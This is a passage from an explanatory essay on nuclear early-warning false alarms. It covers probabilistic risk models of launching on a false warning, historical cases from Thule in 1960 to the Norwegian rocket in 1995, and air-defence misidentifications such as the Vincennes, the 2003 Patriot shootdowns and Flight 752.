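Marsh had already criticised an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey. They counted every display conference as a false alarm, although NORAD's staff settled nearly all of them without involving senior officers. Sennott and Crissey also treated retaliation as automatic once time ran out, although people would still have to order it.

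An invented example shows how this kind of calculation works. Suppose that a crisis brings ten false alarms on average, that they arrive at random, and that resolving one takes four minutes on average. Let *W* be the window, counted from the alarm, and *m* the mean resolution time. The share of alarms still unresolved when the window closes is

*u* = exp(−*W*/*m*),

where exp(−*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. If *N* is the average number of alarms in a crisis, the chance that at least one outlasts the window is 1 − exp(−*Nu*).

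| Window | Alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 37% | 97% |
| 6 minutes | 22% | 89% |
| 22 minutes | 0.4% | 4% |
| 24 minutes | 0.25% | 2.4% |

Two extra minutes reduce the share of unresolved alarms by about 39 percent whatever the window, but they prevent far more of them when the window is short. Going from four minutes to six reduces the expected number of unresolved alarms from 3.7 to 2.2, while going from 22 to 24 reduces it from 0.04 to 0.025. With a four-minute window, cutting the mean resolution time from four minutes to two would help more than adding two minutes to the window. Only 14 percent of alarms would then go unresolved, and the chance of at least one would fall to 74 percent. If leaders had 22 minutes but acted after 10, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm would rise from 4 percent to 56 percent.

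Leaders may still decide not to launch in response to an unresolved alarm. If they would launch in response to one unresolved alarm in a hundred, the chance of a launch during the crisis would be about 3.6 percent with the four-minute window and 0.04 percent with the 22-minute window. If they would launch in response to one in 10,000, both figures would be about a hundred times smaller. Marsh also pointed out that leaders who keep deliberating will eventually learn whether the alarm was real. If the system predicts impact in 10 minutes and nothing has landed after 15, the alarm was probably false.

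### Estimating the risk per year

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how likely the United States or Russia is to launch on a false alarm in a given year. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of events that could cause it. A false alarm starts a war only if it becomes serious enough to reach a national leader and the leader decides to launch. The tree includes ordinary false alarms and nuclear terrorist attacks mistaken for an attack by the other country. The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a constant average rate.

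The model assumes that both countries require two kinds of sensor to agree in calm periods but switch to launch on warning in a crisis, when an unresolved display conference can count as serious evidence of an attack. Barrett and colleagues based this partly on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account of NORAD's procedures. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the other side's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence. High tension could therefore count as one of the two, and a false alarm on one sensor could count as the other. In a crisis, NORAD could also treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

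The switch also raises the model's most likely value for an American President's decision time, from about 15 minutes to 20 for a land-based missile and from zero to about 3 for a submarine-launched one. It lowers the standard of evidence, as happens in Schelling's spiral, but unlike the spiral it gives leaders a few more minutes in which they might discover a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing uncertain values from chosen ranges. They put the annual probability of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely, based on one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. They assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days and that the mean resolution time is between one and six minutes. The preprint of their article gives a median risk of 0.9 percent a year and a mean of 2 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders believe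 a warning only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

They also estimated how two changes would affect the median annual risk. The first was keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The second, an idea from the researcher Pavel Podvig, was lowering the alert level of nuclear forces half the time.

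| Change | When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines moved back | Calm or crisis | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Submarines moved back | Crisis only | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Alert lowered half the time | Calm or crisis | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Alert lowered half the time | Crisis only | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Moving submarines away has a large effect because, in the model, Russian leaders have almost no time to decide about a missile from a nearby submarine, so nearly every such alarm takes longer to resolve than the time available. Only about 1 percent of alarms would do so if leaders had 16 minutes, the most likely value for a land-based missile under launch on warning, and the mean resolution time were 3.5 minutes. The benefit depends on the other country believing that the submarines have moved. A government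 could exploit that belief by secretly bringing them back for a surprise attack.

The estimate for lowering alert is much less informative because the model assumes that no false alarm can cause a launch while alert is low. Under that assumption, halving the time on alert must roughly halve the risk.

### Testing the assumptions

The guesses that most affect the results are about what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues found no case of a leader considering a launch on a false warning during a US-Russian crisis, so they gave every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent equal weight, which makes the average 50 percent. If the true probability were 1 percent, their estimate of the risk from crises would be about 50 times too high. For calm periods they had one case, Russia's decision not to launch after detecting a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and from it they calculated an average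 launch probability of one in three. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence about its annual probability. Going 37 years without one is enough to reject an annual probability above 8 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it is compatible with both 2 percent and 0.2 percent. The chance of 37 years without a nuclear war would be 47 percent if the true risk were 2 percent a year, and 93 percent if it were 0.2 percent.

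Results for long windows depend heavily on the assumed distribution of resolution times. Suppose that, in the invented example, 95 percent of alarms take an average of 3 minutes to resolve and the other 5 percent take an average of 23. The overall mean is still 4 minutes, but about 2 percent of alarms now outlast a 22-minute window, five times as many as before. The chance that at least one alarm does so during the crisis rises from 4 percent to 18 percent. A few difficult alarms can therefore affect the risk more than the average resolution time does. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of exponentially distributed resolution times rests mainly on mathematical reasoning.

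Marsh's figure of 19,467 years depends even more on independence, the assumption that a false alarm on one sensor does not make one on the other more likely. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that requiring two kinds of sensor does not protect against faults elsewhere in the system, such as the failed computer chip that made NORAD's system show an attack in 1980. If just one false alarm in a thousand had a cause that made both sensors appear to show an attack, Marsh's average wait would fall to about 950 years.

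Real missile launches can also coincide with false alarms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. With 55 tests and one false alarm a year, a test would begin within 27 minutes after a false alarm about once every 350 years. Most of these coincidences would probably be harmless because the launch and impact points would not match, but they would still give officers more to sort out when time was short.

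The data are also old and limited. Barrett and colleagues used NORAD's figures from 1977–1983 because NORAD has not released false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and they assumed that Russia's system behaves like the American one. Podvig (2025) calls the record of nuclear incidents sparse and says much of it comes from memoirs and interviews, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. False alarms are only part of the total risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes and the escalation of conventional wars.

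Later evidence contradicts Marsh's account of the six threat assessment conferences. She wrote that in each case the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch, so a call to the site showed that the alarm was false. But the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes a case from October 1979 in which a radar site in Oregon itself registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile. A call to that site could have appeared to confirm the attack.

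## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Marsh, Barrett and the other modellers had to assume how long a serious false alarm lasts and what exposes it. Declassified documents, official inquiries and later interviews give partial answers for a few real alarms. The best known occurred in the American warning system in 1960, 1979 and 1980, in the Soviet system in 1983 and in the Russian system in 1995. Staff usually doubted the warning within minutes, though for different reasons, and in some cases forces moved before officials concluded that the alarm was false.

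### The radar and the moon, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on North America. The radar had been in service for only a few days. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed the highest of five threat levels, meaning a 99.9 percent certainty of attack.

The Thule radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and its computer matched the echo to a recent one, so the moon looked like a group of objects a few thousand kilometres away. The 99.9 percent figure was reliable only if the programmers had accounted for everything the radar might detect, and they had not included the moon.

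Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, was in charge that day. He asked where Khrushchev was and learned that the Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack very unlikely. NORAD also checked with the radar crew. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that the radar could give about 15 minutes of warning and that staff quickly understood the report to be false, but it does not say how quickly. Most of the dramatic detail comes from later accounts, which are a poor guide to the timing. After the false alarm, engineers changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

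### Exercise data, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The picture came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, so it looked realistic.

The best account of the next few minutes is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and within a minute they had noticed discrepancies that a real attack could not have produced. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars had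 detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally.

The Pentagon's command centre still called a threat assessment conference, one stage below the conference that includes the President. Its members judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began and did not call the higher conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time to reach that judgement as eight minutes, and says the test data ran for three.

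Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post built for a President to run a nuclear war, without the President aboard. Some later accounts describe a much larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019) describes a full alert of the missile and bomber forces. But Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The memo is stronger evidence because Brown wrote it within two weeks and had access to military records, although his department had a reason to reassure the President.

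UPI (2019) exaggerates when it claims that the military's computer network could order preparations for war by itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980 and found that only trained personnel could direct any action in response to a warning (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980).

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's investigators never established this. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money.

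Brown assured Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) records that test data entered the live system as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the first case, the computer at a radar site treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, where staff recognised the error immediately.

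### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered all bomber and tanker crews on alert to board their aircraft and start the engines.

According to NORAD's chronology, published by the National Security Archive, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first display of the false warning, and NORAD declared "all clear" about a minute later. SAC deliberately acted before it could be sure, because bombers had only a few minutes to escape a missile fired from a nearby submarine and crews could switch their engines off again. The crews soon shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft.

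The incident continued for another half hour. SAC's screen began to show land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference 14 minutes after the first warning, and NORAD judged the data false a minute later. Nine minutes after that, the duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

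The higher-level conference triggered its own procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false. It stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first display, by which time a real missile from the Soviet Union would have landed.

Officers gave three reasons for disbelieving the display. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The last clue was partly luck, because the officers would have had less reason for suspicion if the fault had sent the same plausible number to every post.

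NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, they showed false missiles again, and SAC crews restarted their engines. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), this alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference. NORAD formally rejected it in under four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes, even though NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

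Investigators traced both alarms to a 46-cent chip in equipment that put NORAD's findings into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages through this equipment to check that the lines worked. The test messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, which turned the tests into false warnings of an attack.

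### Who received the night-time call

In a much-repeated story, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, a former member of the national security staff, told the story in his 1996 memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him.

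The National Security Archive first dated the call to 9 November 1979, but the alarm that day occurred in the morning, Washington time. Kimball, an arms control advocate, used the same date in the version of his article that Inter Press Service published as *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). He changed the date to 3 June 1980 after the Archive released more documents.

The June alarm fits the hour of the call much better. Odom wrote at the time that he had listened to that night's conference and found it "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. But the story attributes the alarm to exercise data, which caused the November alarm, so Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two. The call went no higher than Brzezinski, and neither alarm led to the conference that would have brought in Carter.

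On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine's missile. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the call Odom received at four in the morning, in which NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system. The predicted impact point was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. He considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The National Security Archive reports that Odom argued that autumn against launching missiles on electronic warning at all, because he thought the sensors were not good enough to show that an attack was under way.

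### Repairs after 1980

After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD changed its line-checking message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending, which they had been unable to see before. SAC had previously told its duty officer to alert crews at any indication of attack. It now told him to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first under most conditions.

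That last change added a quick check that caused a slight delay. A bomber crew could lose some of the few minutes it had to escape, but SAC would no longer treat an error in one communications line as an attack.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditor, blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and software design. It also described years of trouble in NORAD's computer upgrade, which began in 1968. In the mid-1970s, eight contractors worked on the upgrade under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Joint Chiefs also required NORAD to use standard military computers that did not meet its needs. GAO told Congress that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, despite GAO's warnings about these problems. Two months later, the exercise data appeared on NORAD's screens.

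Senators Hart and Goldwater blamed the poor equipment partly on government purchasing rules, under which a typical upgrade took five to seven years, and wanted NORAD exempted from them. GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. It instead recommended exempting NORAD from the requirement to use the Joint Chiefs' standard computers.

The Air Force also built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, so programmers no longer had to test new software on the live warning system. By 1985, according to GAO, fixing the chip and the testing problems had cost more than $16 million. False reports were still occurring, and computers at different command posts processed the same data differently.

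### Petrov's report, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. Four more reports followed within minutes. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

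David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for the *Washington Post* in 1999, wrote that Petrov judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began. Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and still had faults, and staff watching the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radars could not check the alarm immediately, because a missile from the United States takes many minutes to rise above their horizon. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was never certain, and that he felt relieved 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

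Petrov told his superiors that the alert was false. He had no authority to launch anything, though popular accounts often suggest that he alone kept the alarm from leading to a Soviet launch. Kimball writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but according to Hoffman, the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically because so many launch reports had arrived so quickly.

If he had confirmed the warning, the General Staff and the political leadership would still have had to decide what to do, and they could have waited for radar data. Historians do not know whether they would have waited. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its relations with the United States were very poor. A confirmation from the officer closest to the satellite data would have made restraint harder.

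Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds into the satellite's sensors. Engineers revised the software, and the Soviet Union later added satellites that watched the American missile fields from a different angle. Petrov said his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook during the alarm. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Petrov and a few other retired officers, so the times and exact sequence of events are less certain than those of the American cases.

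### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew much higher than earlier research rockets from that site, and on Russian radar it looked at first like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners had long worried that an attack might begin with a single missile, which would explode high above Russia and blind its radars before the main attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

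President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects a Russian president to his senior commanders and lets him authorise a launch. Activating it let Yeltsin follow the rocket and consult his commanders, but was not an order to fire. No public record shows that anyone advised him to launch.

The radars soon showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol argued in *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (2000) that satellites also helped by showing no launches from the American missile fields. In *Cold War Doctrines Refuse to Die* (1998), Hoffman took the alarm seriously, but noted that many Russians had dismissed Yeltsin's statement as an attempt to distract them from the war in Chechnya. The evidence supports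 the claim that the warning reached the President, but not the common claim that he was minutes from ordering an attack. Norway and Russia later improved how they passed on notices of rocket launches.

### How long the alarms lasted

The times below run from the first warning, and "disputed" marks values on which accounts conflict or which rest on one person's unconfirmed word.

| Alarm | Time to impact, if real | Judged false | Alert over | Forces that moved |
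|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | About 15 minutes | Quickly, exact time unknown | Unknown | None reliably documented |
| Exercise data, November 1979 | Up to 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | Doubts within 1 minute, formal finding in under 6 (disputed, 8 in one account) | Unknown | Ten fighters and an airborne command post; missile and bomber crews (disputed) |
| Chip, 3 June 1980 | Up to 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | About 3 minutes | 33 minutes | Bomber and tanker crews started engines; Pacific command post took off |
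| Chip, 6 June 1980 | Up to 30 minutes | Under 4 minutes | 17 minutes | Bomber and tanker crews started engines |
| Petrov, September 1983 | About 30 minutes | Under 5 minutes (disputed) | About 23 minutes (disputed) | None known |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | About 15 minutes or less | Several minutes (disputed) | 24 minutes at most | None known; Yeltsin's briefcase active (disputed) |

In the three American alarms of 1979 and 1980, staff rejected each warning well within the half-hour that a land-based missile takes to arrive. The margin would have been much smaller for a missile from a nearby submarine. Six minutes of checking would have used up all the time that Marsh calculated a President would have in that case.

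The alarms also kept forces on alert after people had begun to doubt them. On 3 June, NORAD gave its first all clear after three minutes, but SAC's crews stayed in their aircraft for another half hour. In a tense period, the Soviet Union might have noticed this activity. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

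### How near to war

The official inquiries disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. GAO reported in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are partly compatible, because bomber crews can start their engines too early without bringing the President any closer to ordering a launch.

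The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less reassured than the senators. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treated the alarms as what the sociologist Charles Perrow had called normal accidents, failures that complex and tightly connected systems will eventually produce however carefully people run them. The line-checking message is a good example, since NORAD had added it as a safeguard. Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. He thought officials learned too little from them, because they blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape and did not question the design of the command system. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had a similar worry in November 1979, when he wrote to the Secretary of State that he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

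Later analysts are just as divided over how close such incidents came to nuclear war. Lewis and others (2014) argue that many came quite close, while Tertrais (2017) argues that none has come close since the Second World War. Baum and colleagues, who contrast these two reviews, compiled a list of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They did not score the incidents for closeness because doing so depends on subtle historical interpretation.

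Much of the dispute is about whether catching a false alarm shows that the system is reliable. Catching one is good evidence of this if the safeguard would probably have worked whoever was on duty. In November 1979, any officer who checked the satellites and radars would have seen that they contradicted the display, and officers at two command posts noticed this within a minute. This supports Hart and Goldwater's confidence in the system.

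Petrov's case is weaker evidence that the system was sound, because so much depended on one man. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he thought it lucky that he was on duty that night. But his case is not good evidence that a launch was close either, because nobody tested the safeguards above him.

The number of decisions still needed before a launch is a rough measure of how dangerous a false alarm was. By that measure, the Norwegian rocket came closest to causing a launch, since the warning reached a president who could order an attack. But it was a single rocket in a calm period, and its track soon showed that it was harmless. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 indicated far more missiles, but they ended when at least one more conference was still needed to bring in the President.

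The peaceful outcomes of past false alarms are weak evidence of safety, as are the years without a nuclear war. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war, few people would have survived to study it. Even if each of five false alarms had a one-in-five chance of causing war, all five would end peacefully about a third of the time.

The records also have large gaps. NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by its own equipment before June 1980, and its staff could only estimate two or three a year. Reviewers heavily censored Brown's memo to Carter about the June alarms before releasing it. Soviet records are even scarcer, and minor failures that staff ignored would have left little trace in either country.

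### Time, second sensors and low tension

Political tension can make officers more likely to believe the same warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a calm period the chance of an attack beginning at a given moment is one in a million, and that a display showing missiles is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than at other times. When the display shows missiles, the chance that an attack is under way rises to only about 0.1 percent. In a severe crisis, officers might start from a chance of one in 100, and the same display would raise it to about 91 percent.

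Now suppose that working satellites detect nothing, and that they would miss only one large attack in 1,000. The chance of a real attack in the crisis falls from 91 percent to about 1 percent. When tension is low, commanders can therefore recognize a false alarm almost from the political situation alone, as they nearly could in 1960, when Khrushchev was in New York. In a crisis, they depend much more on the second sensor.

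A sensor that detects no attack is reassuring only if it is independent and staff trust it. If officers think the enemy may have sabotaged the satellites, the lack of a satellite warning no longer reassures them. Blair's account of NORAD's crisis rules suggests that this was a real possibility, since under those rules an unexplained sensor failure could count as a sign of attack.

The 1979 and 1980 alarms happened when relations were poor but there was no military crisis between the superpowers, so they are weak evidence of how staff would have treated the same displays during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Sagan found a false alarm from that crisis. On the morning of 28 October, operators of a radar in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the area around Tampa, Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch had been running when a satellite came over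 the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The report came too late for anyone to act on it. No second radar exposed the error, and NORAD knew the report was false only when nothing exploded.

More time helps only if it brings new evidence. When NORAD's display was wrong in 1979 and 1980, the lack of satellite detections was useful evidence almost immediately, because the satellites would already have seen any launches. In June 1978, a conference over a radar warning lasted seven minutes. Staff could be sceptical of that warning without consulting another sensor. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that the radar was one of the last an incoming missile would pass, so others should already have reported it.

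Petrov had to wait much longer because the satellite was the faulty sensor and the radars could not yet detect incoming missiles. Until they could, he relied on his own doubt about the warning. If the satellite had reported missiles from submarines close to the Soviet coast, he might have had no time to wait for other evidence.

A second sensor is much less useful for ruling out an attack when the missile or rocket is real. On 14 March 1980, Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles in a training exercise. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the American airborne command post began to taxi before the conference ended five minutes later. Satellite and radar data could have matched for both that launch and the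 Norwegian rocket, because both were real. Staff needed a few more minutes of tracking to see that neither was an attack.

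## Air-defence errors and accidental missile launches

Air-defence crews often have only seconds or minutes to judge a warning, and several have fired because of a false one. Investigators have reconstructed many of these mistakes in detail, partly from the systems' recordings. Their reports are the best available evidence of how people make decisions in so little time when real weapons are ready to fire.

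### Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and missiles and could track many aircraft at once. The missiles launched only after the captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key, so a human was in the loop.

The airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used and flew towards the *Vincennes* while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after radar first detected the aircraft. Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision. He had less than a minute to make the final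 decision because he wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 nautical miles.

The crew's first error was to misidentify the airliner. A sailor queried its transponder, a device that replies with an identifying code, and received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had not adjusted his equipment to follow the airliner. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued the idea.

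The *Vincennes* was able to communicate with higher command. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the ship told the regional task force that it intended to fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The task force agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The task force was relying on what the ship had reported, so its agreement was not an independent check on the identification.

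Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not giving off the electronic signals he expected from an attacking fighter. The information he received over the next minute or so was worse. A sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Aegis's recordings show that it was climbing throughout, and the crew's consoles displayed its altitude correctly, but the large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude. His chief adviser on air defence had a console directly in front of him but passed the reports on without looking at it. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, which was enough time to glance at the console.

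Investigators called in a Navy medical team, which suggested that stress had led the crew, already convinced they faced an F-14, to misread the evidence. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead explains that Rogers asked about the aircraft using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which was descending. If so, he received accurate information about the American jet rather than the aircraft he meant, and the way the computers handled track numbers was partly to blame.

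The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than he had.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he was told, but disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal and criticised the adviser for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, since a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, found no culpable conduct on the ship, and held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. He also recommended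 redesigning the displays so that a captain could find vital information quickly.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's operators correctly read their display, which wrongly showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

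The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the computer classified the aircraft this way. The computer identified missiles by their flight path and their failure to answer a friend-or-foe query. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted query because nobody had loaded the codes.

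The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The British board of inquiry thought that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. In the terms used earlier, this training made their latency shorter than the resolution time. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar.

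The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters, not that it could fire without a person's approval.

The British board blamed the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire, the training, the missing communications links and the aircraft's transponder, among other things. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The two findings are compatible, but the British one suggests changing how crews use the minute they have to decide whether to fire, beyond the transponder repair suggested by the American one.

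On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 over Iraq. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that a false ballistic missile track had appeared and that an officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic-fire mode, so the missiles launched once the launchers were ready, without any further human decision.

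In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. It also found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had almost certainly stopped them all. Crews often need to fire quickly against ballistic missiles, but it was a mistake to apply the same habits where many friendly aircraft were flying.

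### Flight 752 over Tehran, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counter-attack, it deployed mobile air-defence units around Tehran but left the airspace over the city open to airliners. About four hours later, one of those units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

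The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives a timeline that relies heavily on Iran's report. The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and took it for an incoming cruise missile. He tried to report it to his coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds without an answer, he fired. His rules required approval to fire, so he should have held fire when he received no answer.

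An Iranian general had earlier said that the operator had only 10 seconds to decide. The timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch. The general may have been counting from a later point, but his figure suggests greater time pressure than the timeline does.

The operator misjudged the aircraft mainly because his unit's direction indicator was off by about 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport to his south-east would have appeared to be approaching from the south-west. According to DW, Iran's civil aviation authority said in an earlier report that this mistake "initiated a hazard chain". The operator also had reason to expect an attack. The same general said that the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had warned all units, although no American attack came.

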